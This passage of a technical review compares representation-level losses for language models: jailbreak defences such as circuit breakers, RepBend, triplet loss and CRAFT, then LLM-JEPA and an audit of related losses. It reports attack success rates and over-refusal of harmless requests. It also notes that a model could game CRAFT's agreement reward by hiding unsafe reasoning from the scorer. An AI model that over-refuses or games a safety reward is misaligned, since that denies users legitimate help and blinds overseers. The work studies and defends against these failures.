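L_harmful = max{0, d(h′,c) − d(h′,h) + m_h}

where d is a distance and m_b and m_h are margins. Each is a triplet loss, which requires an anchor to be closer to its positive than to its negative by at least the margin. A benign state has its own old position as the positive and the mean harmful state as the negative. A harmful state has the mean harmful state as the positive and its own old position as the negative.

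Suppose the margin is 5, and a benign state has moved 1 unit from its old position and lies 4 units from c. It adds 1 − 4 + 5 = 2 to the loss. If the state were 6 or more units from c, it would add nothing.

A third term keeps the model's word predictions on benign text close to the original ones:

total loss = α L_benign + β L_harmful + γ D(p‖p′)

Here p and p′ are the frozen and trained models' output distributions on benign text, and D is the KL divergence. Simko and colleagues set α, β and γ to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 and took hidden states from layers 20 to 31. Their distance measure weights Euclidean and cosine distance equally, but the margins are 500 and 1,500 and cosine distance can't exceed 2, so Euclidean distance must contribute nearly all of the total at that scale.

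The loss on harmful requests is designed to collapse the hidden states they produce into nearly the same one. If it succeeds, the model can't write a detailed answer to any one of these requests, and a uniform reply such as a refusal becomes more likely.

This contrastive loss is not a bound on mutual information. It compares distances and uses no critic to pick a true partner out of N random candidates. As with InfoBERT's bottleneck, rescaling every vector changes the loss but not the mutual information.

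### Circuit breakers and RepBend as special cases

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also compared a trained model with a frozen copy. As Simko and colleagues write it, the circuit-breaker loss is

α‖b′ − b‖² + β max{0, cos(h′,h)}

The second term pushes each harmful state away from its old direction until the two are perpendicular. It is the harmful triplet loss without the distance to c, with cosine distance for d(h′,h) and a margin of 1, which gives max{0, −(1 − cos(h′,h)) + 1} = max{0, cos(h′,h)}. The benign term is the benign triplet loss with squared Euclidean distance, no margin and no distance to c.

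RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, has four terms:

½‖b′ − b‖ − α‖h′ − h‖ − β × (average cosine similarity between harmful states) + γ D(p‖p′)

Simko and colleagues obtain the first three terms by again dropping the distance from benign states to c and making the harmful margin so large that the maximum never reaches zero. The match is looser than for circuit breakers, because the vectors' average similarity to their mean and their average similarity to each other rise together but are not proportional. If n vectors of length 1 have an average cosine similarity s to their mean, their average similarity to each other is (ns² − 1)/(n − 1). RepBend also includes refusals in the set it pulls together, which draws the states for harmful requests towards refusal.

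| Effect on hidden states | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign states stay near their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful states leave their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful states gather together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benign states keep away from harmful ones | No | No | Yes |

RepBend's loss has no finite margin, so it can keep falling as harmful states move further away, and training has to be stopped at the right moment. The triplet loss gives no gradient for an example once that example satisfies the margin.

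### Results on Llama 3 and Mistral

Simko and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 benign examples from general conversations and 10,000 harmful ones. A second version of the method adds adversarial training, with 30% of its harmful states taken from simulated attacks. They compared both versions with the public circuit-breaker and RepBend models.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The attack columns show success rates, so lower is better. Embedding-level attacks require access to the model's internals. The researchers made six attempts at each of 41 harmful requests and counted the most harmful result. Two automatic judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, rated the answers. The text-attack column shows the success rate, as judged by HarmBench, for the stronger of two text-level attacks.

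| Defence | Embedding, StrongREJECT | Embedding, HarmBench | Text attack | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 100.0 | 52.5 | 63.7 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 29.3 | 90.2 | 13.8 | 63.6 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 39.0 | 73.2 | 11.3 | 60.3 | 49.1 |
| Triplet | 12.2 | 65.9 | 0.0 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| Triplet, adversarial | 4.9 | 75.6 | 3.8 | 63.4 | 74.9 |

The headline fall from 29% to 5% is from 12 of 41 requests to 2. The HarmBench judge still counted 31 of the 41 attacks on the adversarial version as successful. Simko and colleagues attribute the gap to answers that begin by complying and then turn into nonsense, which HarmBench often marks as harmful. If they are right, the defence often works by making the answer incoherent rather than by making the model refuse.

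Models trained with the triplet loss kept most of their general ability. RepBend's GSM8K score fell by 26 points in these tests, but Yousefpour and colleagues measured an average fall of 1.2 points for their Llama 3 model across eight tests, including GSM8K. Differences in how the two teams ran the tests may explain part of the gap.

On Mistral 7B, embedding-level attacks succeeded on 34% of requests with the triplet loss and 41% with circuit breakers, a difference of three requests. When scored by the HarmBench judge, the triplet loss had the higher attack success rate, at 98% compared with 85% for circuit breakers. The Mistral experiments did not include the adversarial version.

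### Which part of the loss helps?

The public circuit-breaker model was trained on different data, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of the loss. The ablation is a fairer comparison because Simko and colleagues trained every version on the same examples. The counts below show how many of 41 embedding-level attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded, according to the StrongREJECT judge.

| Version | Successful attacks |
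|---|---|
| Close to circuit breakers | 9 |
| Harmful states also gather together | 3 |
| Benign states also keep away from harmful ones | 5 |
| Adversarial training as well | 2 |

Gathering the harmful states gave the largest improvement. Separating benign from harmful states, the one property that neither earlier method has, did not help here, although it reduced the success rate of a text-level attack from 1.4% to zero. The last three versions differ by only two or three requests, which is too few to rank them, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

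Harmful states may also be distinct enough to detect without training the model to change them. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on Llama 3's existing hidden states and stopped generation whenever it flagged a token. Average attack success over five settings fell from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Both methods wrongly refused requests at the same rate. The attackers did not know about the classifier, which made the test easier for it.

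### New attacks and new kinds of harm

InfoBERT and RIFT are meant to keep a classifier's label correct when the wording of its input changes slightly. A defence for a text generator has to generalise in other ways, first to types of attack absent from its training.

Zou and colleagues did not train against any particular attack. Average attack success over ten test settings fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. They reported that embedding-level attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 9.6% of the time. Using the same judge and public model, Simko and colleagues reached 39% on an average attempt and 90% with the best of six, so a low success rate can mean that the attack was poorly tuned.

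*SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer between attacks more directly. It trains a small adjustment to the hidden states at layer 12, using examples from only one attack type. A contrastive loss pulls the adjusted state of a disguised harmful request toward the state of a plainly harmful one, which the model already refuses, and pushes it away from the original states of disguised requests and the states of harmless ones. On 50 requests to Vicuna 7B, the success rates of five other attack types fell from 30–84% to 0–8%. Training also used a classifier-based loss, so the contrastive loss may explain only part of the drop.

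Results on kinds of harm absent from training are less encouraging. Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories, trained a model on each and tested it on the others. Protection depended largely on how close the test category was to the training category, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Simko and colleagues did not hold out any category, but they translated harmful examples into five languages and varied the capitalisation. Their defence moved the altered examples' hidden states more consistently than earlier methods did. They did not measure whether the resulting answers were safe.

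### Harmless requests that look harmful

A question about how to kill a Python process is harmless, though it shares words with a violent request. Yousefpour and colleagues used XSTest and the benign part of WildJailbreak to measure how often models answer harmless requests like this.

| Llama 3 8B | XSTest | WildJailbreak, benign |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| Public circuit-breaker model | 85.8 | 52.4 |
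| Circuit breakers, retrained | 84.4 | 89.2 |
| RepBend | 84.1 | 89.2 |

The public circuit-breaker model did well on XSTest but refused nearly half of the WildJailbreak requests. Zou and colleagues had trained the model to preserve its hidden states on data that included XSTest, so that score is weak evidence of how the model handles new requests. Yousefpour and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on data that included WildJailbreak, and compliance rose to 89%. The choice of benign examples therefore mattered far more than the choice between the two losses. The triplet method's benign examples were all general conversations, so it could have the same weakness as the public circuit-breaker model.

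Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful produce similar gradients, so training a model to refuse the harmful ones also makes it refuse the harmless ones. To separate the two, they added a contrastive stage before safety training. The loss pulls together a middle layer's representations of prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those of different kinds, while the later layers stay frozen.

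The contrastive stage raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmless requests on OR-Bench from 59% to 85%, while the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. Adding the same harmless prompts to ordinary safety training left compliance at 59%. The contrastive stage also lowered accuracy from 56% to 51% on the harder ARC science questions and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) later found less benefit in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They trained three models with that method and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on harmful, benign and harmful-looking prompts. The method gave higher compliance in only 7 of 15 comparisons, although it did so on the hard part of OR-Bench with every model.

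GOAL combines a contrastive loss on the last layer with a change to the gradients. For harmless prompts that look harmful, this change removes the gradient directions that harmful prompts share. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Llama 2 7B complied with 66% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning, 69% with the contrastive loss alone, 72% with the gradient change alone and 77% with both. Across five tests, the contrastive loss alone added an average of 4.6 points for Gemma 7B but about 1 point for each of two Llama 2 models.

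A model may distinguish harmful requests from benign ones and still not refuse them. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states diverge most in the late layers. It hypothesizes that some attacks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harmfulness signal is present.

### CRAFT: safe and unsafe reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CRAFT, which contrasts safe with unsafe reasoning.

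CRAFT takes the hidden state of the last reasoning token and maps it to a shorter vector z of length 1. It keeps a reference vector for each of three classes: safe, unsafe and "rethink", for reasoning that needs another look. The main loss is

max{0, η − z·μ_safe + z·μ_unsafe} + γ(1 − z·μ_rethink)

where η is a margin and each μ is a class's reference vector. The printed formula has no class label in it and would pull every trace towards "safe", so the actual training presumably applies the terms by class. A separate InfoNCE loss uses two altered versions of one reasoning trace as the positive pair and the other traces in the batch as negatives. Only this second loss resembles a mutual-information bound, and it does not use the safety labels. A third loss trains a scorer to predict safety from z.

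Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for hidden states near the safe reference vector, for a safe final answer, and for agreement between the scorer's verdict on the hidden state and an outside judge's verdict on the answer.

Luo and colleagues trained two models on 2,500 harmful prompts plus some benign ones, and repeated each experiment with three seeds. Averaged over reasoning and answers on two benchmarks, the harm score fell from 0.524 to 0.099 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 0.567 to 0.062 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The best rival method scored 0.130 and 0.084. Average scores on maths and coding rose by 3 to 4 points. The ablation used the Qwen model:

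| Version | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.099 |
| Without the answer-safety reward | 0.279 |
| Without the safe-region reward | 0.353 |
| Without the agreement reward | 0.371 |
| Without the contrastive stage | 0.423 |

The last row overstates the value of the contrastive stage because removing that stage also removes two rewards that depend on it. Removing either reward alone causes most of the same decline in results. A version that kept a safety scorer but skipped the contrastive losses would isolate the effect of those losses.

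The paper also argues that the agreement reward rules out models that reason unsafely behind a safe answer. Its proof assumes that training can shift the hidden state without changing any output. Under that assumption, a model could also earn the reward by shifting its hidden state until the scorer rates it safe, without changing its written reasoning.

CRAFT also reduced harm under two other types of attack, but its evaluation overlaps with its training. The answer-safety reward uses the same StrongREJECT score as the main tests, and Luo and colleagues also used the second judge, Llama Guard, to help check the training labels. They added benign prompts because training on safety data alone caused over-refusal, but they tested the result on maths and code, not on harmless requests that look harmful. They have not tested attacks designed against the hidden-state mechanism, and each model family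 needs its own training because the reference vectors may not transfer.

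## Two views of the same content: LLM-JEPA and a controlled test of its relatives

*LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) needs only pairs of texts with the same content, such as an English description and the code that carries it out, rather than the harmful or benign labels used by the safety losses in the previous section. It trains a model to predict the hidden state of one text from that of the other, without negatives. Accuracy on the paper's main task rose from 57% to 71% with this loss, but fell to 34% with InfoNCE.

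*Representation Without Reward* (Sengupta, 2026) tested 22 related losses on the same model and datasets and found no dependable gain. The two InfoNCE losses among them changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest, because ordinary fine-tuning already scored 89% on Sengupta's main task, and LLM-JEPA's own gains were below half a point for models that started near that level.

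### How LLM-JEPA works

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, an approach from computer vision. The model receives one view of something, such as part of an image, and predicts the representation of another view instead of its pixels. Huang and colleagues treat a description and its code as two views. Most of their experiments use regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. For example, `.*dog.*[0-9].*` matches lines that contain "dog" followed later by a digit.

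The method adds a cosine distance to ordinary next-token training:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × (1 − cos(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code)))

Enc is the last layer's hidden state at the last token, and Pred is a predictor. The description and its own code form the positive pair.

In ordinary training the code follows the description, so the code's hidden states already contain information about the description, which would make matching the two too easy. Huang and colleagues place both texts in one input but change the attention mask, the table that controls which tokens can draw information from which others. The mask sets every attention score between the two texts to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Each hidden state then depends only on its own text.

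The predictor has no weights of its own. Huang and colleagues append k special tokens to the description, and the model processes them like any other tokens. The hidden state of the last special token is the prediction. With k = 0, the description's last hidden state is itself trained to match the code's.

The model still needs an ordinary forward pass, in which the code does attend to the description, to compute the next-token loss. Running two passes doubles the compute for training but adds none at inference. To reduce this, Huang and colleagues skip the extra loss on a random share α of batches, so training takes 2 − α times the compute of ordinary training. Skipping three-quarters of the batches and raising λ from 1 to 4 gave 73.1% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for the full method with the same total compute.

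The cosine term has no negatives, so on its own it would allow collapse. The next-token loss works against this because the same network has to write different code for different descriptions. The model also needs this loss to generate text, and when Huang and colleagues removed it, the model produced only empty outputs.

After LLM-JEPA training, a linear map could also turn the text vectors into the code vectors almost exactly, with a fitting error of about 4, compared with 3,035 after ordinary fine-tuning. A partial collapse could produce the same result, because vectors that hardly vary are easy to map onto each other. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), which adapts the method to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, tests for collapse more directly. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the vectors had an effective rank of 42 to 44 (roughly the number of directions along which they varied),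 about the same as before training. But that version also blocks gradients through the target vector, so the test does not establish whether LLM-JEPA causes a partial collapse.

### The gains shrink as the baseline improves

Huang and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for ordinary fine-tuning, then searched 20 combinations of k and λ for LLM-JEPA. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds. SYNTH and TURK pair descriptions with regular expressions. SYNTH's descriptions are computer-generated, while people reworded TURK's. A regular expression counts as correct only if it is identical to the reference. Spider tests database queries.

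| Model | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | LLM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SYNTH | 57.3 ± 5.3 | 71.5 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TURK | 22.5 ± 1.9 | 30.9 ± 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 32.4 ± 0.6 | 36.4 ± 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Spider | 47.5 ± 2.4 | 50.6 ± 2.1 |
| OpenELM 1.1B | SYNTH | 12.1 ± 1.8 | 25.4 ± 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SYNTH | 33.7 ± 3.2 | 43.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SYNTH | 74.6 ± 3.6 | 77.2 ± 3.7 |
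| OLMo 2 1B | SYNTH | 87.1 ± 0.4 | 87.5 ± 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | SYNTH | 87.3 ± 0.3 | 87.8 ± 0.3 |

On SYNTH, LLM-JEPA added 9 to 14 points for the three models with the weakest baselines, 2.6 points for Llama 3B and less than half a point for the OLMo models. The largest gains are too big to be seed noise, but the smallest are less certain because the table reports the best of the 20 settings tried for LLM-JEPA.

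The weak effect of λ on SYNTH is also odd. With k = 0, accuracy was 70.4% at λ = 1 and still 66.8% at λ = 0.01, so a hundredth of the weight gave nearly three-quarters of the gain over the baseline. Perhaps the baseline was in a poor state that almost any small extra loss would have disturbed. Pairing each description with the wrong code would have tested this.

Huang and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from the second loss rather than better word prediction, because the next-token loss curves overlapped while accuracy differed by 19 points. But exact match magnifies small differences in per-token accuracy, which could be hard to see on a loss curve. If errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 95.5% to 97.2% raises exact match on a 12-token expression from about 58% to 71%.

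To test downstream generalisation, Huang and colleagues pretrained a model from scratch on groups of paraphrases, with an extra loss for predicting each paraphrase's hidden state from the previous one. They then fine-tuned it without that loss on reviews. The extra loss in pretraining raised accuracy from 56.6% to 57.8% on two-class film reviews and from 26.5% to 27.2% on five-class Yelp reviews. Both gains were statistically significant, but the models were only slightly better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer in a capable model.

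### Why InfoNCE might have failed

In an ablation on SYNTH, Huang and colleagues replaced the cosine term with other losses. They kept λ = 1 and the same learning rate for every version.

| Second loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.29 ± 5.32 |
| Cosine distance (LLM-JEPA) | 71.46 ± 1.34 |
| Mean squared error | 70.64 ± 2.05 |
| Cosine distance, code predicts text | 65.70 ± 2.63 |
| InfoNCE, τ = 0.07 | 34.40 ± 6.10 |
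| Euclidean distance | 2.22 ± 0.07 |

InfoNCE did 23 points worse than no second loss, and its results varied most between seeds. The batch size would help explain this, since it determines the number of in-batch negatives and the log N ceiling, but neither the paper nor the guide to its code, galilai-group's *LLM-JEPA*, gives it.

The result for Euclidean distance suggests that λ = 1 was a poor basis for comparison. Mean squared error and Euclidean distance both fall as two vectors approach each other, yet mean squared error scored 71% and Euclidean distance 2%. For vectors of 2,048 numbers that are 50 units apart, the gradient of the Euclidean distance has length 1, about 20 times that of the mean squared error, which is 2 × 50/2,048, or about 0.05.

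InfoNCE has a similar problem. The gradient of the cosine loss with respect to the similarity always has size 1. For InfoNCE, the gradient with respect to the positive's similarity has size (1 − p)/τ, where p is the positive's softmax probability. If all candidates start with equal scores, this is 10.7 with four candidates and 14.1 with 64. InfoNCE at λ = 1 could therefore start more than ten times as strong as the cosine loss, whatever the batch size.

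In a separate test of such an imbalance on SYNTH, accuracy was 45.8% when the cosine loss had ten times the weight of the next-token loss, and 1.4% when it had a hundred times the weight. These results are only roughly comparable to those for InfoNCE, because InfoNCE affects training less once the model can identify the positives. But Huang and colleagues report no separate tuning of λ or τ for InfoNCE, so its low score may mostly reflect a bad setting.

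The negatives could also do harm. SYNTH combines a small set of phrases, such as "the string 'dog'", "a vowel" and "a number", so many of its expressions are nearly the same. For example, `.*dog.*[0-9].*` and `.*truck.*[0-9].*` differ in one word, but InfoNCE treats each as a negative for the other's description. At a temperature of 0.07, most of the repulsion comes from close matches like these, and a larger batch would contain more of them.

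InfoNCE sometimes does better than a cosine loss. *VL-JEPA* (2025) describes a model that predicts text embeddings from images and video. With batches of 512, the model generally did better when trained with InfoNCE, although it answered questions about images better when trained with the cosine loss. The model uses the embeddings directly for classification and retrieval, as did the earlier tests where contrastive training helped most.

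### Semantic Tube Prediction

LLM-JEPA needs paired texts and a second forward pass. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, dropped both requirements. Their new loss picks three random positions s < r < t in one text and compares the directions between their final hidden states:

L_STP = 1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s)

The loss is 0 if the path from h_s through h_r to h_t is straight, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it doubles back. It uses no negative examples. The idea behind it is that the hidden states of an error-free text follow a nearly straight path over short distances, so sideways movement is noise.

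Under ordinary fine-tuning the loss was about 1.4, which the paper compares to Brownian motion. But a random walk would average about 1, because its steps are independent, while unrelated points would average about 1.5, because h_r enters the two differences with opposite signs. The final hidden states of an ordinary model therefore look more like unrelated points than a path, as expected, since each is used to predict a different next token.

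The main claim is that the new loss makes training more data-efficient. On SYNTH, a model trained with the new loss on a sixteenth of the data matched ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. Training on the smaller sets ran for proportionally more epochs, so the number of updates stayed about the same. The best λ on SYNTH was 0.02, and larger values sometimes made accuracy fall sharply.

The paper explains the claim with mutual information. Suppose m hidden states each carry information about a token Y and are independent once Y is known. Then

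H(Y | X₁, ..., X_m) ≥ H(Y) − m × I(Y;X)

so a model needs at least (H(Y) − ε)/I(Y;X) hidden states to reduce the uncertainty to ε. If each hidden state is a signal plus Gaussian noise, the information rises with the signal-to-noise ratio, and the minimum m falls.

This argument gives only a minimum, and a lower minimum does not mean training will need less data. It also counts hidden states that describe the same token, not training examples. Huang and colleagues could not measure the signal-to-noise ratio directly, so they inferred its rise from better accuracy and data efficiency. That inferred rise is therefore not independent evidence for why accuracy improved.

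### The audit's two InfoNCE losses

Sengupta's audit kept the model, data and scoring fixed and changed only the second loss. It trained only the small LoRA matrices added to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for four epochs on 8,000 examples in batches of four. Each loss used the final hidden states from the ordinary forward pass, without encoding the description and code separately. Most results are averages over three seeds and 500 test examples.

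The first InfoNCE loss splits each answer into two halves and averages the hidden states in each. A small network turns the averages into vectors a and c of length 1, and the loss for a batch of B answers is

L_halves = −(1/2B) Σ_b [ log( exp(a_b·c_b/τ) / Σⱼ exp(a_b·c_j/τ) ) + log( exp(c_b·a_b/τ) / Σⱼ exp(c_b·a_j/τ) ) ]

The two halves of one answer form the positive pair, and the opposite halves of the other answers are the negatives.

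The second loss follows van den Oord and colleagues' contrastive predictive coding. A linear predictor g takes the hidden state at the middle position t and tries to identify the one k positions later:

L_time = −(1/B) Σ_b log( exp(g(h_{b,t})·h_{b,t+k}/τ) / Σⱼ exp(g(h_{b,t})·h_{j,t+k}/τ) )

Here the positive is the later hidden state from the same answer, and the negatives are hidden states at the same position in the other answers. Both losses use τ = 0.07. The p-values below come from tests that pair each run with the baseline run with the same seed.

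| Training | TURK accuracy | Change | p | SYNTH accuracy | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.67 ± 1.68 | | | 88.93 ± 0.42 | | |
| InfoNCE on halves | 50.73 ± 1.10 | +0.07 | 0.97 | 88.80 ± 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.42 |
| InfoNCE over time | 50.87 ± 0.64 | +0.20 | 0.77 | 89.20 ± 0.53 | +0.27 | 0.42 |

Neither loss helped, and neither caused a drop close to the 23 points in LLM-JEPA's ablation. But both were weak tests of InfoNCE. A batch of four gives each anchor only three negatives, which limits the mutual-information bound to 2 bits. Sengupta names the small batch as the main limitation of the first result.

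The matching task may also have been too easy. As in Nath and colleagues' reward model, both hidden states have access to the prompt, so the model could match two halves by the description they share without learning how the expression works. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes a related argument about ordinary text: a passage and its continuation share their author's wording and style, so matching them rewards attention to wording and style. LLM-JEPA's mask prevents one view from containing the other.

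### Losses on the last tokens kept the model from stopping

In early runs of the audit, models with ordinary fine-tuning scored between 4.2% and 35.8%, while every model trained with an extra loss scored 0% because it could no longer end its answers.

A model that generates text has to predict when to stop. After the last character of an expression, its hidden state must give a high probability to the marker that ends the turn. The extra losses acted on that hidden state and made the marker less likely, so the model kept writing. A correct expression followed by extra characters fails an exact-match test.

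Sengupta excluded the last two positions from the extra loss. Excluding only the last one had not solved the problem, because the last hidden state also depends on the one before it through attention. The next-token loss still covered the whole answer, including the marker.

LLM-JEPA applies its loss to the last token of each text, where this conflict is most likely, yet its cosine version improved accuracy. This might be because cosine distance allows all expressions to have similar final states, which suits a position where they all need the same prediction, while InfoNCE requires those states to differ between expressions. This explanation remains a guess because Huang and colleagues did not report how often their InfoNCE models failed to stop.

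### Correcting for 22 chances to succeed

Sengupta treated a p-value below 0.10 as a reason to look further. In 20 independent tests of losses that have no effect, the chance of at least one apparent success at this threshold is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

Four losses that reshape the distribution of hidden states scored 0.5 to 0.9 points above the SYNTH baseline, with p-values of 0.06, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.50. None passes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold of 0.10 by the number of tests, giving 0.10/4 = 0.025. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.10/4, the next with 0.10/3 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The smallest p-value here, 0.06, is above 0.025, so none passes under Holm either.

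The best result on TURK is harder to dismiss. A loss that penalises bends in the path of hidden states, measured relative to stored paths for similar prompts, raised accuracy by 2.53 points (p = 0.003). Sengupta states that no result survived correction for multiple tests, but this one does if the correction covers only the 22 losses on TURK, which sets the threshold at 0.10/22, or about 0.0045. Including the tests on SYNTH lowers the threshold to about 0.0023, and the result no longer survives. An unpaired test gave p = 0.16, and when Sengupta trained the models again for another experiment, the gain was 2.0 points (p = 0.09). The loss may well have a small effect, but three seeds are too few to establish it.

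The audit also shows that a single run can be misleading. One loss gained 2.73 points on its first seed, which would have made it the best on TURK, but its average gain over three seeds was 0.40 points.

The audit can't rule out gains of a point or two, because it could easily have missed them. With the variation typical of TURK, an observed gain had to reach about 2.5 points to pass the 0.10 threshold and 3.7 points to pass 0.05. A true gain of exactly the required size would pass only about half the time. The audit could, however, have detected a gain like LLM-JEPA's 8.5 points on TURK.

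### Changing the hidden states without changing the answers

Many of the losses did change the hidden states. The table compares some of them on TURK using two measures. The first is the average cosine similarity between hidden states in the answers, a measure of anisotropy. The second is the average angle in radians between consecutive steps along an answer, which would be about 2.09 for unrelated points.

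| Second loss | TURK change | SYNTH change | Similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| InfoNCE on halves | +0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 2.03 |
| InfoNCE over time | +0.20 | +0.27 | 0.11 | 1.96 |
| Semantic tube | +0.60 | +0.07 | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| Fewer bends, relative to similar prompts | +2.53 | +0.60 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| Even spread in all directions | +0.73 | +0.87 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
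| Matching halves without negatives | +0.60 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.99 |

Average similarity ranged from 0.02 to 0.76, but accuracy stayed within three points of the baseline. This is further evidence against treating low anisotropy as a goal in itself, since the loss with the largest gain on TURK also made the hidden states far more alike.

Such changes can leave the answers unchanged because the model outputs only the highest-scoring token at each step. Suppose the output matrix gives "dog" a score of 8 and "truck" a score of 5. If an extra loss changes the hidden state so that the scores become 7 and 5.5, the model still outputs "dog". Exact-match accuracy changes only when a different token has the highest score somewhere in the expression.

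Sengupta also measured whether the extra losses pushed the weights in the same direction as ordinary training. The gradient cosine is

ρ = (∇L_aux · ∇L_LM) / (‖∇L_aux‖ ‖∇L_LM‖)

where the gradients cover all the trained LoRA weights. A value of 1 means that both losses call for the same change, and −1 means that they call for opposite changes. At 0, a small step that lowers one loss leaves the other almost unchanged.

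For the losses that penalise bends, ρ was between −0.11 and −0.05 on TURK and between −0.69 and −0.49 on SYNTH. These losses therefore did something ordinary training was not already doing, and on SYNTH they worked against it. The values near zero are weaker evidence, because two random directions among millions of weights are also nearly perpendicular. Those values are consistent with the angles that Veitsman and colleagues, and Li and Zhu, measured for other contrastive losses.

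Sengupta then tried two ways of linking the extra loss to the output. The first measured each bend by how much it would change the next-token probabilities. All five versions scored 1.2 to 2.5 points lower than the corresponding loss with ordinary distances. The second, decoder-visible JEPA, predicts a later hidden state, passes both the prediction and the true state through the output matrix, and compares the resulting token probabilities. It also rewards a clear lead for the correct next token. Its gradient cosine was +0.19, just below the success threshold of 0.20 that Sengupta had set in advance. Accuracy on TURK rose by 0.93 points (p = 0.48).

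Sengupta concludes from these results that hidden geometry and exact-match accuracy are only weakly linked in this kind of fine-tuning. The results support this well for the losses that straighten paths or change the spread of hidden states, but not for the two InfoNCE losses, which hardly changed either measure and have no reported gradient cosine. Those two may have failed only because they had little effect on the model.

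The geometry of hidden states may matter more when a task depends on it directly. Sengupta cites *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026), in which a similar straightening loss raised an agent's success at reaching goals by 20 to 60%. That agent plans by following gradients through its hidden states, so the shape of those states affects how well it plans.

### Why the two baselines differ by 30 points

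The SYNTH baseline was 57.29% for Huang and colleagues and 88.93% for Sengupta, with the same model. The table compares the two set-ups.

| | LLM-JEPA | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | LoRA, rank 32; all weights in one check |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 for LoRA; 0.00002 for all weights |
| Epochs | 4 | 4 |
| Batch size | Not stated | 4 |
| Views | Description and code encoded separately | One forward pass |
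| Seeds | 5 | 3 for LoRA; 5 for all weights |
| SYNTH baseline | 57.29 | 88.93 for LoRA; 88.40 for all weights |
| TURK baseline | 22.49 | 50.67 for LoRA; 48.72 for all weights |

LoRA's accuracy depends heavily on the learning rate. Huang and colleagues also tried LoRA at rank 32 (the rank sets the size of the added matrices) but kept the learning rate at 0.00002. Accuracy was 6.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 7.5% with LLM-JEPA. Sengupta used the same rank with a learning rate of 0.0002 and reached 88.9%.

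But the learning rate does not explain the gap in full fine-tuning. Sengupta trained all the weights at 0.00002, the rate Huang and colleagues had chosen, and still reached 88.4%. Too little training does not obviously explain the gap either. When Huang and colleagues trained for more epochs, their baseline rose to about 56% and then fell to 51.5%, while LLM-JEPA reached 71.8%. Other possible explanations include the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and how each study formatted and scored its examples.

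Part of the gap could come from how the expressions end. *Semantic Tube Prediction* reports accuracy separately for SYNTH expressions that end in `.*` and in `.*.*`, which match the same lines but count as different answers. Ordinary fine-tuning got 29.9% of the first kind right and 28.0% of the second. LLM-JEPA got 68.9% and 32.0%, and the newer loss got 88.5% and 68.0%. But in the audit, hardly any errors came from adding characters to a correct expression, and counting such answers as correct would have raised the baselines by only 0.1 points.

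A weak baseline also affects how to interpret the data-efficiency claim. In the audit, ordinary training on 400 TURK examples scored 30.3%. That is higher than the 22.5% Huang and colleagues' baseline reached with the full dataset, and close to LLM-JEPA's 30.9%. On TURK, a better training set-up saved about as much data as the new loss reportedly saves on SYNTH.

The audit is still not a replication of either method. Its semantic tube loss used four positions instead of three, and the peak λ of 1.0 was 50 times the best value Huang and colleagues found for SYNTH. It never tested that loss on small training sets. Two related losses improved results on parts of TURK, one by 1.0 points with 5% of the data and the other by 1.7 points with 50%, but neither gain remained significant after correction for the 15 tests in that experiment.

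No loss in the audit used LLM-JEPA's separate views. The closest one matches halves without negatives and adds a predictor and a slowly updated target, but it takes both halves from one forward pass. Sengupta incorrectly describes LLM-JEPA as raising an already high SYNTH baseline by about six points. The fine-tuning gain was 14 points from a baseline of 57%, and the six-point gain came from a model trained from scratch, which rose from 54.4% to 60.6%.

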